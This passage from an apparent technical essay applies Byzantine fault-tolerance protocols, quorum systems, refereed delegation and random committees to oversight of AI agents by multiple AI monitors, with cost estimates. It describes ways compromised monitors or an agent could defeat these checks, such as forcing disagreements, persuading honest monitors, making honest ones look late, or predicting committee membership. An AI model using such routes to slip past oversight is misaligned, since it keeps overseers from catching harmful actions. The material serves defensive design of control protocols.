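With four machines, HotStuff saves no messages and takes eight network trips instead of three. Its advantage at that size is in replacing a failed leader, which takes no more communication than an ordinary view, while PBFT needs on the order of n³ signatures for the same step. Yin, Malkhi and colleagues designed HotStuff for blockchains with hundreds or thousands of machines, and note that the older protocols were meant for four or seven, which is closer to the number of monitors an overseer is likely to run. Later versions have reduced the delay. *HotStuff-1* (Kang, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) saves two network trips compared with an earlier successor by sending clients an early confirmation, and its message count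 still grows only in proportion to n.

HotStuff's leader does much the same job as a gateway, but the other machines don't have to trust it. Although a dishonest leader can waste a view, it can't forge the votes. HotStuff needs the additional steps to provide this protection.

### Why the worst case grows with f²

HotStuff's message count is linear per view, but its worst-case total grows faster because compromised leaders can force extra views. If 33 of 100 machines are compromised and each becomes leader in turn, HotStuff can need 34 views and up to about 27,000 messages. Dolev and Reischuk (1982), in *Bounds on Information Exchange for Byzantine Agreement*, proved that deterministic protocols can't avoid some growth of this kind. Any such protocol that tolerates f faults has a case in which the uncompromised participants send at least (1 + f/2)² messages, even with signatures.

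The proof assumes that a participant who hears nothing rejects the action. (If silence meant approval, the same argument would work with the verdicts swapped.) It considers an honest commander who orders approval, and a group B of 1 + f/2 faulty participants. The members of B never write to one another, and each acts like an honest participant that failed to receive the first f/2 messages sent to it. Everyone outside B is honest and must approve.

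Now suppose that one member of B, called p, receives at most f/2 messages from outside the group. In a second scenario, p is honest, but the participants who sent it those messages are faulty and withhold them. The rest of B is still faulty, so there are at most f faulty participants. Now p receives nothing and rejects. But p acts towards the others exactly as before, so they notice no change and approve. Honest participants have reached opposite decisions, which the protocol was supposed to prevent. Every member of B must therefore receive at least 1 + f/2 messages, and since B has 1 + f/2 members, the total is at least (1 + f/2)².

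The minimum is low for small groups, at four messages for f = 2 and about 306 for f = 33, but it grows with the square of f. *Byzantine Consensus is Θ(n^2)* (2022) shows that protocols can match this growth even when messages may be late for a while. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (Civit and Gilbert, 2023) extends the bound to every non-trivial form of agreement, so weakening what the participants have to agree on doesn't avoid the quadratic growth.

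A trusted gateway does help, because the proof works only if anyone who sends p a message can be made faulty. If one of those senders is a gateway that never fails, p can rely on a single message from it. This is why 2n messages are enough with a gateway.

Randomness is another way around the bound, as *Reaching Univalency with Subquadratic Communication* (2026) notes. To cut p off, an attacker has to know in advance who will write to p. If the participants pick their recipients at random, an attacker who has to choose whom to corrupt beforehand will probably miss some of those who write to p. This doesn't work against an attacker who can watch a message go out, corrupt its sender and withdraw the message before it arrives. The expected number of messages still has to grow with n² against that attacker, according to *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds, Expected O(n^2)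 Communication*.

The same paper presents a randomised protocol that takes ten rounds on average, regardless of f, against an attacker who chooses in advance which monitors to compromise. Dolev and Strong's protocol takes f + 1 rounds, which is fewer when f is below nine, so few overseers would gain from switching. The assumption about the attacker fits a monitor whose training went wrong, because it was compromised before the exchange began. The assumption is less safe if the agent can read the exchange and win over monitors during it.

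### What a message costs when the monitors are models

For AI oversight, most of these differences hardly matter. A signature is typically less than a hundred bytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in well under a millisecond. If a hundred monitors ran PBFT among themselves with 200-byte messages, all 19,800 messages would total about 4 megabytes. Sending each monitor its own copy of the 20,000-token record would take about 8 megabytes, and having the models read it would cost two dollars.

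Communication is even less of a concern for the company with seven monitors and four replicated gateway servers. The servers exchange 24 messages per action if they use PBFT. If every server also contacts every monitor and gets an answer, that adds 56 messages, for a total of 80. These messages cost practically nothing compared with the 14 cents that the models' reading costs.

The number of messages starts to matter when the monitors read each other's text. Suppose n monitors discuss each action for three rounds, and each writes 300 tokens per round that all the others read. The discussion adds n(n − 1) × 300 × 3 tokens of reading, compared with n × 20,000 for the record.

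| Monitors | Tokens read in the record | Tokens read in the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80,000 | 10,800 |
| 7 | 140,000 | 37,800 |
| 23 | 460,000 | 455,400 |
| 100 | 2,000,000 | 8,910,000 |

Discussion and reading the record add about the same overhead at 23 monitors. Few overseers will run that many, but the number at which they are equal depends on the length of the record. If the record has only 2,000 tokens, as it might for a single e-mail or payment, discussion adds more overhead than reading with as few as four monitors.

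This sum also understates the cost of discussion. The models have no memory between calls, so the software has to supply the record again in each round. For four monitors and three rounds, that means another 240,000 tokens, or 24 cents on top of the original 8. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which reduces this cost but doesn't remove it. Discussion is also slower than PBFT, whose three phases might take a third of a second. A model that writes 50 tokens per second needs six seconds for its 300 tokens, so three rounds add at least 18 seconds.

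### Can language models reach agreement by talking?

The added overhead might be justified if discussion reliably produced agreement. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer of ETH Zurich tested whether it does, using a deliberately easy game. Each agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, it sends all the others a proposed number with a short justification, reads theirs, and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeed if they all hold the same number and one of them started with it. No agent has a reason to prefer any particular number.

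In 600 games without an adversary, the agents succeeded 41.6% of the time overall, 46.6% with four agents and 33.3% with sixteen. An ordinary program would succeed every time in one round, for example by having every participant adopt the smallest number.

Most failed games ran out of time, and agents seldom settled on a wrong number. This was also true when Berdoz and colleagues added between one and four saboteurs to a group of eight honest agents. For an overseer, a stalled discussion is safer than a wrong decision, but resolving it may require expensive human review. The better of the two models succeeded in 75.4% of games when the instructions didn't mention possible saboteurs. If monitors failed to agree on a quarter of all actions, and a human reviewed each of those for five dollars, review would cost an average of about $1.25 per action, many times the cost of reading the record.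 Telling this model that saboteurs might exist lowered its success rate to 59.1%, even though there were none. This is a problem for oversight because monitors ought to know that some of the others may be compromised.

These figures probably overstate the problem for current monitors. Both models were small versions of Qwen3, and the larger succeeded 67.4% of the time overall, compared with 15.8% for the smaller, so more capable models may do much better. Choosing between approval and rejection is also easier than settling on one of many numbers. But the saboteurs followed only one strategy and couldn't send different messages to different agents, so a real attacker could do more damage.

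The classical filters that Anand and Pappas put around their agents can repair much of this. Before an agent updates its own value, its filter discards the most extreme values it has received. The filters restored agreement when every agent could communicate with every other, and improved it in sparser networks.

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, rely even less on the models to reach agreement. In their system, DecentLLMs, several worker models answer a question independently, and evaluator models score every answer on five criteria. Ordinary code then combines each answer's scores by taking their *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. A minority of extreme scores can't move this point very far. The system selects the answer with the highest combined score.

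On 100 exam questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times. Two simulated schemes in which agents vote on a leader's answer were right 64 and 50 times, though these figures depend on an assumption about how good the leader's answer would be. DecentLLMs had a larger advantage in speed. It took about 221 seconds however many agents were compromised, while the leader-based schemes slowed with each successive bad leader. Replacing a leader in HotStuff takes a few short messages, but each new attempt in these schemes requires calling the models again. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) makes the same objection to leader-based designs.

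In one test with eight honest evaluators, DecentLLMs chose a correct answer with up to six compromised evaluators, but with seven it chose the compromised worker's answer, even though eight of the fifteen evaluators were honest. If all eight had given the same scores, the geometric median would have equalled those scores exactly. The other seven could influence the result only because the honest evaluators disagreed, and counting the verdicts correctly doesn't fix that.

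In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), agents adopt the answers of more confident neighbours, and the group then picks the answer with the highest average confidence. With six of seven agents "Byzantine", the group still answered every question correctly when a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise correct answers, estimated confidence from the models' internal activity. This result seems to make the earlier caution unnecessary.

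No voting rule can tolerate six traitors out of seven, and this scheme doesn't either. The "Byzantine" agents were weaker models trying to answer correctly, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside GPT-4o-mini, so they correspond to fooled monitors rather than compromised ones. Zheng and colleagues chose ten questions per task because the stronger models usually got them right and the weaker ones often didn't. A compromised monitor would claim to be completely confident, and *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* criticises the scheme for assuming that such a monitor would report its confidence honestly. Even without lying, the version that relied on stated confidence got only 30% of the safety questions right in a fully connected network. The probe may be harder to deceive, but it requires access to the models' internals, and no agent in this experiment was trying to deceive it.

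### Let software count and models judge

The evidence favours using ordinary software to reach agreement between monitors, rather than having them discuss each decision. The software's protocols come with mathematical proofs, whereas discussion adds more overhead and may never finish. A compromised monitor could also use the discussion to persuade honest ones to give wrong approvals.

The best argument for discussion is that monitors may notice different things. One might spot the retention policy that the other three overlooked, and in a simple count those three would outvote the only monitor that was right. An overseer can keep some of this benefit by having the monitors discuss a case only when their first verdicts are split. One round, in which each of four monitors rereads the record along with the others' reasons, takes about 84,000 tokens, or 8 cents. If a human review costs five dollars,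 this pays for itself if it settles one split vote in sixty correctly. To limit the risk of persuasion, the gateway could pass on only evidence it can check, such as the signed policy, and leave out the monitors' arguments.

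## Does every monitor have to examine every action?

Monitors usually don't all have to examine every action. A gateway that needs f + 1 approvals can ask f + 1 monitors first and call the rest only if those disagree. If a program can replay what they disagree about, the gateway can settle the disagreement without calling more monitors. When several gateways share information, each can consult part of a group of monitors, as long as any two parts overlap enough. These methods save less work when compromised monitors try to increase the overhead, and one of them spreads the work without reducing it.

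### Calling the other monitors only after a disagreement

In the standard arrangement for factual questions, one gateway has 2f + 1 monitors and executes an action if f + 1 approve it. In *staged calling*, the gateway first calls only f + 1 of them. If they all approve, it executes the action. If they all reject, it stops, because the other f monitors couldn't supply f + 1 approvals. If the verdicts are mixed, or an answer is missing, it calls the other f monitors and counts all the verdicts.

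Staged calling is safe because every action that runs still has f + 1 approvals, at least one of them from an uncompromised monitor. It is also live. The first group always has an uncompromised member, so it can't unanimously reject a good action. Either the whole group approves the action, or the gateway goes on to call every monitor and gets approvals from all f + 1 uncompromised ones.

With staged calling, the gateway stops calling monitors once the remaining verdicts can't change the result. It therefore always reaches the decision it would have reached by calling them all at once, and it lets through no more bad actions.

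If d is the chance that the first group disagrees, the expected number of calls is

> f + 1 + f × d.

With f = 2 and a 5% chance of disagreement, checking an action takes 3 + 2 × 0.05 = 3.1 calls on average instead of 5. Checking the backup command would cost an average of 6.2 cents instead of 10.

The method also works when the overseer allows for honest mistakes, but the first group then needs q monitors. Planning for one compromised monitor, three wrong approvals and one wrong rejection required seven monitors and five approvals. Suppose none of the seven is actually compromised and each independently rejects 0.4% of good actions. The first five then all approve a good action 98% of the time, so the gateway makes about 5.04 calls on average, which cost 10 cents instead of the 14 cents for calling all seven.

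### What compromised monitors can do to the cost

Compromised monitors can reject good actions just to trigger the second stage. Suppose two of five monitors do this, and the gateway picks its first three at random. Only one of the ten possible groups of three contains neither compromised monitor, so the first group disagrees with probability 0.9, and the expected number of calls rises to 3 + 2 × 0.9 = 4.8.

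| f | Calling everyone | Staged, 5% disagreement | Staged, f monitors forcing disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.05 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.10 | 4.80 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.15 | 6.91 |
| 5 | 11 | 6.25 | 10.99 |

The saving almost disappears when some monitors are compromised, which is when the extra monitors are needed. Calling the additional monitors one at a time lowers the average number of calls from 4.8 to 4.5, because the gateway can stop at the third approval. In any case, the gateway never makes more calls than it would by asking every monitor.

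The main drawback is delay. If a verdict takes ten seconds, a disagreement extends the wait to twenty, or thirty if the gateway calls the last two monitors one after the other. The overseer also needs enough capacity to call every monitor, since compromised monitors can force disagreements on many actions at once.

Staged calling can also miss warnings. Suppose all five monitors are honest, but only two of them notice that a command would delete backups the company needs. A gateway that calls all five gets three approvals and two rejections, and a cautious overseer could have it send such a close vote to a person. With staged calling, the first group has a one in ten chance of being exactly the three monitors that missed the problem. The command then runs, and nobody learns that the other two would have objected. For actions that are hard to undo, it seems worth paying the extra 4 cents to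 call all five monitors.

### Servers that sleep until they are needed

Replicated servers can save work in the same way. Castro and Liskov (1999) suggested that f + 1 copies of a service's data might be enough, but left the details open. Wood, Singh and colleagues (2011) worked them out in *ZZ and the Art of Practical BFT Execution*. Their system, ZZ, keeps f + 1 replicas running and f asleep, and wakes the sleeping ones if the answers differ or one is late. It still needs 3f + 1 machines to agree on the order of requests, though these need less computing power than the replicas.

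In a test where four web services shared four machines and each request took 10 milliseconds to process, ZZ handled 33% more requests than a version with 2f + 1 running replicas. The gain grows with the processing each request needs, as it does when separating agreement from execution, so model monitors should benefit more than web services.

Wood and colleagues prove that the expected number of running replicas is less than (1 + r)f + 1, where r is the chance that something wakes the sleeping replicas. Either a faulty replica or a false alarm about a slow one can wake them. If each replica is faulty 1% of the time, and false alarms occur 2% of the time when no replica is faulty, r is about 5%. For f = 2, the formula again gives 3.1.

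Much of ZZ's complexity comes from waking a replica that has missed earlier requests. The replica has to fetch up-to-date data from other replicas, some of which may be faulty, and check that data before using it. Monitors that start every check without memory avoid this problem, because the gateway can send a newly called monitor the record.

Late answers are harder to deal with. ZZ waits for a fixed multiple of the time that the first answer took. If the multiple is four and the first answer arrives after five seconds, the others have another twenty seconds. A short limit wakes sleeping replicas unnecessarily, while a long one lets faulty replicas delay every answer until just before the limit expires. Neither problem affects safety. With model monitors, however, a compromised monitor could make all the honest ones look late by answering instantly without reading anything. Basing the limit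 on the length of the record would avoid this.

ZZ also shuts down at least one faulty or slow replica after each wake-up, so the same replica can't keep triggering wake-ups. This is easier to justify for servers that should all return identical answers than for monitors, because the monitor that disagreed may have been right.

### Keeping a shared record of suspicions

So far, one gateway has decided about one action at a time, but some attacks become visible only across several actions. Suppose an agent opens a file of passwords in Dublin on Monday, and a monitor records this as odd but not clearly forbidden. On Thursday, the same agent asks the gateway in Oregon to e-mail an archive to an outside address. This request looks much worse to someone who has seen Monday's note.

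The company could store such notes on several machines, in case some of them are compromised. If every operation had to reach all of them, one unresponsive machine could block everything. Each gateway therefore writes notes to some of the machines and reads from some of them, and the two sets have to overlap enough for one gateway to find what another stored. A company with a single gateway doesn't need these machines, because the gateway can keep the notes itself.

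*Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) derives how large the overlap must be. Suppose n machines store the notes, up to f of them may be compromised, and a quorum of q machines takes part in each operation. To write a note, a gateway gets the latest timestamps from a quorum, picks a higher one, and sends the note to a quorum with that timestamp. To read, it queries a quorum and takes the valid note with the highest timestamp. The test for validity depends on whether the notes are signed.

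If they are, a compromised machine can hide a note but can't alter one. The reader only has to reach one uncompromised machine that has the latest note, so any two quorums must share at least f + 1 machines. Malkhi and Reiter call this a *dissemination quorum system*. Since the overlap is at least 2q − n, the smallest quorum that works has

> q = (n + f + 1) / 2, rounded up.

As with several gateways that must agree, q can't exceed n − f, which again requires n > 3f.

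If the notes are unsigned, f compromised machines can all report the same invented note. The reader therefore accepts a note only if at least f + 1 machines report it. To make sure that f + 1 uncompromised machines can report the genuine one, any two quorums must share 2f + 1. This is a *masking quorum system*, with

> q = (n + 2f + 1) / 2, rounded up,

and it requires n > 4f. With one compromised machine, the company needs at least five, and each operation uses four. Any two quorums then share at least three machines, of which at least two are uncompromised.

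Signatures aren't enough if the monitor writing the notes may be compromised. It could call the agent suspicious in one signed note and harmless in another, give both the same timestamp, and send them to different machines. Malkhi and Reiter handle this with masking quorums and an extra exchange of messages. Each machine tells the rest of the quorum which note it received, and the machines accept a note only if the whole quorum reports the same one. Any two quorums share some uncompromised machines, which endorse only one note per timestamp, so two conflicting notes can't both be accepted.

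### How much work falls on the busiest member

The *load* of a quorum system is the share of operations that its busiest member handles when the operations are spread as well as possible and nothing has failed. With a hundred machines, four of them compromised, and unsigned notes, the formula gives quorums of 55 machines. If the gateways choose evenly among these quorums, each machine takes part in 55% of operations.

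Malkhi, Reiter and Wool proved in *The Load and Availability of Byzantine Quorum Systems* how far a better choice of quorums could lower this figure. Let c be the size of the smallest quorum. Every operation uses at least c of the n machines, so the busiest machine handles at least c/n of the operations. Any two quorums share at least 2f + 1 machines, so every operation also uses at least 2f + 1 of the c machines in that smallest quorum. The busiest of those c machines therefore handles at least (2f + 1)/c of the operations.

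Small quorums reduce the first fraction but raise the second. Multiplying the two gives (2f + 1)/n whatever c is, so they can't both be smaller than its square root:

> load ≥ √((2f + 1)/n).

For n = 100 and f = 4, this is √(9/100), or 30%. Reaching it would take quorums of 30 machines instead of 55.

One way to get closer is to arrange the machines in a grid and build each quorum from whole rows and columns, so that the rows of one quorum cross the columns of any other. Malkhi and Reiter's original grid used one column and 2f + 1 rows in each quorum, but it needs at least 3f + 1 rows in total. For f = 4 that means 13 rows, so a ten-by-ten grid of a hundred machines is too small.

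In a later grid, each quorum consists of three full rows and three full columns, which contain 30 + 30 − 9 = 51 machines. Any two quorums overlap in more than the required nine machines, because they either share a whole row or column of ten or cross in 18 places. This lowers the load only from 55% to 51% and makes the system more fragile. Eight silent machines, one in each of eight rows, stop all operations because they leave only two complete rows and a quorum needs three. The plain quorums of 55 still work with 45 silent machines.

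The overseer can use smaller quorums by accepting a small chance that they overlap too little. In *Probabilistic Quorum Systems*, Malkhi, Reiter and colleagues (2001) pick each quorum at random and require the reader to find the latest note with a probability of at least 99.9%. Quorums of 38 are then enough. On average, the 38 machines a reader asks include about 14 uncompromised ones with the latest note and only 1.5 compromised ones, so the reader can require about seven matching reports. Four compromised machines can't produce seven matching reports, so the remaining risk is that the reader misses a genuine note.

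| Machines used per operation (n = 100, f = 4) | Plain quorums | Grid | Random quorums | Lower bound without random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed notes | 53 | 36 | 24 | 22.4 |
| Unsigned notes | 55 | 51 | 38 | 30 |

Malkhi and colleagues had in mind a use where a rare miss does little harm. AT&T Labs had designed an electronic voting system for Costa Rica, with more than a thousand voting stations, that had to stop people from voting twice. One repeated vote might go undetected, but anyone who tried it on a large scale would almost certainly get caught. An AI agent, however, may need to succeed only once. If the gateways check the record a thousand times a day, a miss rate of one in a thousand allows about one missed note a day.

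The guarantee also depends on the quorums being random, and Malkhi and colleagues warn that the system has to enforce this. Two groups of 38 machines drawn from a hundred can have no machine in common, so an attacker who can choose which machines a gateway queries can prevent it from finding Monday's note on Thursday.

Readers also have to know f, the number of compromised monitors the system can survive, to decide how many matching reports to require. Malkhi and Reiter point out that this information could guide an attacker. They describe an alternative in which readers take the most common answer and don't need to know f. It requires n ≥ 5f, and its load is always at least one half.

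### Does a lower load reduce overhead?

Load measures how evenly the work is spread, but an overseer who pays each time a monitor reads an action also cares about the total amount of work. Suppose two gateways must not approve conflicting actions, four monitors may be compromised, and the monitors sign their approvals. With thirteen monitors, each action needs nine approvals, so the average monitor handles 69% of the actions. With a hundred monitors, that share falls to 53%, but each action needs 53 approvals. At 2 cents per reading, the cost per action rises from 18 cents to $1.06.

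A lower load is useful when members can't take on more work, as with human reviewers who can judge only so many cases a day. Model providers can usually run more copies of a model, so the total number of readings matters more. For stored notes, neither figure matters much, because looking up a few hundred bytes on 55 machines takes almost no computation. Quorum systems are therefore good for keeping a shared record reliable, but they don't save many model calls.

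### Settling a dispute by replaying one step

Staged calling needs the other f monitors because the gateway can't tell which side of a disagreement is right. For some questions, though, it can find out with little computation. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) considers a client with little computing power that gives the same program to several servers. Its method, *refereed delegation*, guarantees the client the right answer as long as one server is honest, and the client can act as the referee.

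A running program passes through a sequence of states, where a state is everything in its memory at one moment. If two servers start from the same state and report different results, there must be a first step at which they part ways. The referee finds that step as follows:

- It asks both servers for a *hash* of their state halfway through. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same one.
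- If the two hashes match, the servers diverged in the second half. If not, they diverged in the first half.
- The referee repeats the question for the half in dispute until only one step is left. A program with a billion steps takes about thirty questions.
- The referee runs that one step itself, starting from the state that both servers accept, and rejects any server whose next state is wrong.

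An honest server can't lose, because every hash it sends is correct. A dishonest one can choose where to depart from the program, but it must depart somewhere to produce a different result. With more than two servers, the referee can compare them in pairs and drop the losers.

Tolerating f dishonest servers takes f + 1 servers in total, the same number as when every correct verdict comes with evidence. Here the evidence is a step of the computation that the referee replays, and the referee does this only when there is a dispute. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) includes a working prototype for Windows programs, which was practical in the paper's tests on cloud servers.

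In the backup example, two monitors might disagree about whether a clean-up script deletes only files older than ninety days. Each could run the script on a copy of the directory and log every step. The gateway would then find the first entry where the logs differ and check the date of one file. With this method, the gateway would need two monitors instead of three to tolerate a compromised one. But it can't replay a step to settle a disagreement about whether "free up disk space" covers old backups.

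### Replaying the monitor itself

A monitor's verdict is also the result of a computation, since a model is a program that turns a record into an answer. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted refereed delegation to neural networks, whose states can take up many gigabytes. When two providers disagree about a training result, Verde finds the training step at which they diverged, then the single operation within that step where they differ, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

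The providers can also keep twenty checkpoints instead of saving every state. They then rerun only the disputed interval, saving twenty finer checkpoints within it, and repeat this on each smaller disputed interval. The repeated work is 1/20 + 1/400 + … of the original training, or less than 6%. Checking a model's answer works the same way, except that there are no training steps to search through.

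All this requires honest providers to get exactly the same numbers, which they normally don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different graphics processors add in different orders, so two honest providers could appear to contradict each other.

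Verde therefore comes with a software library, RepOps, that fixes the order. This makes the processors less efficient. Running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 98% longer. A 1-billion-parameter version took 58% longer on one processor and 218% longer on an older, smaller one.

With a slowdown of 98%, refereed delegation to two providers takes almost as much compute as four ordinary runs of the model. Three ordinary monitors with a majority vote take only three runs and also tolerate one compromised member. To tolerate f compromised members, refereed delegation needs f + 1 slowed-down runs and a majority vote needs 2f + 1 ordinary ones, so at this slowdown refereed delegation takes less compute only if f is greater than 49. With a slowdown of 58%, it takes less from f = 2. Refereed delegation still takes far less compute than cryptographic proofs of correct computation, which need only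 one provider but, according to Arun and colleagues, take more than 10,000 times as much compute as the computation itself.

The implementation handled only programs that fit on one graphics processor and used 32-bit arithmetic. Developers usually spread large models over many processors and use less precise numbers to save memory, so applying the method to a capable monitor would take further engineering.

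Verde's guarantee also covers only whether a provider ran a particular model correctly on a particular record. This helps if the overseer distrusts the hardware's operator, who might otherwise replace a rejection with an approval. It doesn't help if the model itself is compromised, because an honest provider running the same model will reproduce its wrongful approval exactly. And if every provider is dishonest, the client accepts a wrong result. Arun and colleagues therefore want providers that are unlikely to collude or to share a weakness, such as reliance on the same data centre.

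For oversight, replaying what a command does looks more useful than replaying the model that judged it. Combined with staged calling, it would save little in ordinary operation, where disagreements add only 0.1 calls per action in the five-monitor example, but it would save more under attack. A compromised monitor that misreports which files a script deletes would trigger a replay, which takes little compute, instead of two more readings of the record. This would keep the average near 3 calls per action instead of 4.8. The monitor could avoid the replay by objecting on a point of judgement, and the gateway would then have to call the other two monitors.

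## How does the cost grow with the fraction of monitors that are compromised?

In a fixed group of monitors, the cost grows slowly with the *compromised fraction* β (the share of available monitors that is compromised) until β reaches a limit, beyond which no number of monitors is enough. If the gateway instead draws a few monitors at random from a large pool, the cost rises slowly at first, then more and more steeply as β approaches the same limit.

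### A fixed group with a known limit

Suppose a company has ten monitors that answer factual questions for one gateway. If at most one is compromised, the gateway can call any three and require two approvals, which costs 6 cents per action in the backup example. The gateway has to call two more monitors for each additional one that could be compromised, so allowing for four takes nine calls and costs 18 cents.

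With five of the ten monitors compromised, β is one half, and no rule is both safe and live. A larger group has the same problem if half its monitors are compromised. If several gateways must agree, the limit is one third, so at most three of the ten monitors can be compromised.

All this assumes that the overseer knows a limit on how many monitors in the particular group are compromised. Sometimes the overseer has only an estimate for a large pool, for example that 30% of a thousand monitors are compromised. Calling 601 of them would guarantee an honest majority but cost about $12 per action. A *committee*, a group drawn at random from the pool to judge one action, can be much smaller if the overseer accepts a small chance that it lacks an honest majority.

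### Committees drawn from a large pool

Each member of a random committee is compromised with probability β, so on average the committee has the same compromised fraction as the pool. A committee is *bad* if at least half its members are compromised. Let k be the size of the committee and δ the highest probability of a bad committee that the overseer will accept.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far an average can stray by luck. The average of k independent draws, each between 0 and 1, exceeds its expected value by t or more with a probability of at most e^(−2kt²). Here the expected value is β and the committee turns bad at ½, so t = ½ − β. Requiring the bound to be no larger than δ gives

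> k ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2(½ − β)²).

When several gateways must agree, the limit is ⅓ instead of ½. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the pool, so the same committee size works for a thousand monitors or a million. Committee size is inversely proportional to the square of the distance to the limit, so halving that distance quadruples the committee. *Carnot* (2023), a blockchain protocol design, derives the same kind of growth near the one-third limit.

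Hoeffding's inequality covers many kinds of draws, so it overestimates the size needed for this one. The exact chance of a bad committee is the sum of the binomial probabilities of every bad outcome, and it allows somewhat smaller committees. With δ at one in a million, the sizes are:

| β | Honest majority, Hoeffding | Honest majority, exact | Under one third compromised, Hoeffding | At least one honest member |
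|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 23 | 127 | 6 |
| 20% | 77 | 51 | 389 | 9 |
| 30% | 173 | 131 | 6,217 | 12 |
| 40% | 691 | 553 | impossible | 16 |
| 45% | 2,764 | 2,249 | impossible | 18 |

At 2 cents per reading, securing an honest majority costs 46 cents per action when β is 10%, $2.62 when it is 30% and about $11 when it is 40%. At 35%, a committee needs about 240 members and costs nearly as much as the $5 human review it is meant to replace. So for an overseer who pays for every reading, random committees stop being worthwhile well before β reaches one half.

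Accepting more risk shrinks committees only in proportion to ln(1/δ), so going from one in a million to one in a thousand halves the Hoeffding figure. *Biscotti* (2018), a system in which computers train a shared model without a central server, allows a 1% chance of a compromised majority and uses 26 members at a β of 30%. If a company's agents take a thousand actions a day, a 1% chance would mean ten compromised committees a day, compared with about one every three years at one in a million.

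Approaching the one-third limit requires a much larger committee. *chainBoost* (2024) uses a looser approximation than Hoeffding's and a δ of one in 100,000. It calculates 1,244 members for a β of 25% and 9,326 for 30%, so raising β by five percentage points makes the committee 7.5 times as large.

This makes trusted hardware more valuable than in a fixed group. *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* (2018) gives its machines the trusted log that Chun and colleagues designed, which raises the limit on compromised members from one third to one half. At a β of 25% and a δ of about one in a million, committees then need 80 members instead of more than 600. In a fixed group, the same log saves at most a third of the machines.

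### When one honest member is enough

If every correct verdict comes with evidence, the committee fails only if all its members are compromised. That happens with probability β^k, so the overseer needs

> k ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/β).

This formula still applies when half or more of the pool is compromised, and the size grows slowly, as the last column of the table shows. Even if 90% of the pool were compromised, 132 members would be enough.

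Committees of the same sizes keep bad actions out when verdicts are bare approvals, if the gateway requires every member to approve. But when β is 30%, 98.6% of committees of twelve contain a compromised member that could block good actions.

*A Two-Layer Blockchain Sharding Protocol Leveraging Safety and Liveness for Enhanced Performance* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes Reticulum, a protocol that uses two sizes of committee. A small committee accepts a block of transactions only by unanimous vote. If the vote isn't unanimous in time, a larger committee that includes the small one decides by majority.

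For AI monitors, this means calling randomly chosen committees in stages. At a β of 30%, the gateway would first call twelve monitors, and call 119 more only if the twelve didn't all approve. Suppose the compromised monitors behave like honest ones, and every monitor rejects 0.4% of good actions, the rate Anthropic measured for its own. At least one of the first twelve then rejects a good action about 5% of the time, so a good action takes 18 readings on average and costs about 35 cents, compared with $2.62 for calling all 131 at once. If the compromised monitors reject everything, the average rises to about 129 readings.

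Xu and colleagues' protocol allows only a third of the whole pool to be compromised, even though its larger groups can tolerate the compromise of almost half their members. They explain that the pool needs this margin because groups are drawn at random, and if β were close to one half in the pool, some groups would have a compromised majority far too often.

### Honest mistakes bring the limit closer

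The table assumes that honest members never err. Suppose each of them independently misses 17% of bad actions, as Anthropic's monitor did. At a β of 30%, a randomly drawn member approves a bad action with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.17, or about 42%. This has the same effect on a majority vote as raising β from 30% to 42%, and it increases the Hoeffding figure from 173 members to about 1,050. A majority vote stops working once β reaches about 40%.

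A higher threshold recovers much of the loss. If honest members wrongly reject only 0.4% of good actions, a random member approves a good action about 70% of the time. The best threshold is halfway between 42% and 70%, at about 56% of the committee. With that threshold, about 360 members are enough. The limit on β also rises back to about 45%. It can't return to one half, because a gateway can distinguish good actions from bad ones only if the good ones get more approvals.

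### How Algorand sizes its committees

Algorand is a cryptocurrency whose participants use randomly chosen committees to agree on each new block of transactions. Each unit of currency a participant commits to the system counts as a separate ticket in the draw, so splitting money among many accounts doesn't improve anyone's chances. Benhamouda, Blum and colleagues studied the protocol as it runs in practice in *Analyzing the Real-World Security of the Algorand Blockchain*. Algorand's designers planned for a β of 20%.

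Algorand's protocol has seven kinds of committee, with expected sizes from 20 to 6,000. The committee that votes first on a proposed block averages 2,990 members and needs 2,267 matching votes. The committee that certifies the result averages 1,500 members and needs 1,112 matching votes. Algorand's specification lists the same sizes and thresholds.

These committees are far larger than the 77 or 389 members in the table for a β of 20%, mainly because the designers accepted much less risk. Benhamouda and colleagues prove that the chance of too many corrupted members in any of the voting committees is at most 2⁻¹²⁸ per iteration, or about 3 in 10³⁹. With δ set to that value, the one-third formula gives 2,496 members, which is close to the size of the first voting committee.

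The bounds are much weaker for the opposite failure, in which a committee has too few honest members to reach its threshold. For two of the committees that restart a stalled vote, Benhamouda and colleagues could show only that this happens at most once in 4,096 iterations. An overseer might well accept a similarly weak bound on stalled votes. If each one leads to a five-dollar human review, a rate of one in 4,096 adds about a tenth of a cent per action, whereas a wrongly approved action might delete the company's backups.

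Algorand can use thousands of members because each one only checks and signs a short message. If 2,990 models each read the record of the backup job, checking one command would cost almost $60.

### What random selection assumes

The agent must not be able to predict which monitors will be on the committee, or it could tailor its action to them. A trusted gateway can prevent this by drawing the members only after the agent has submitted the action.

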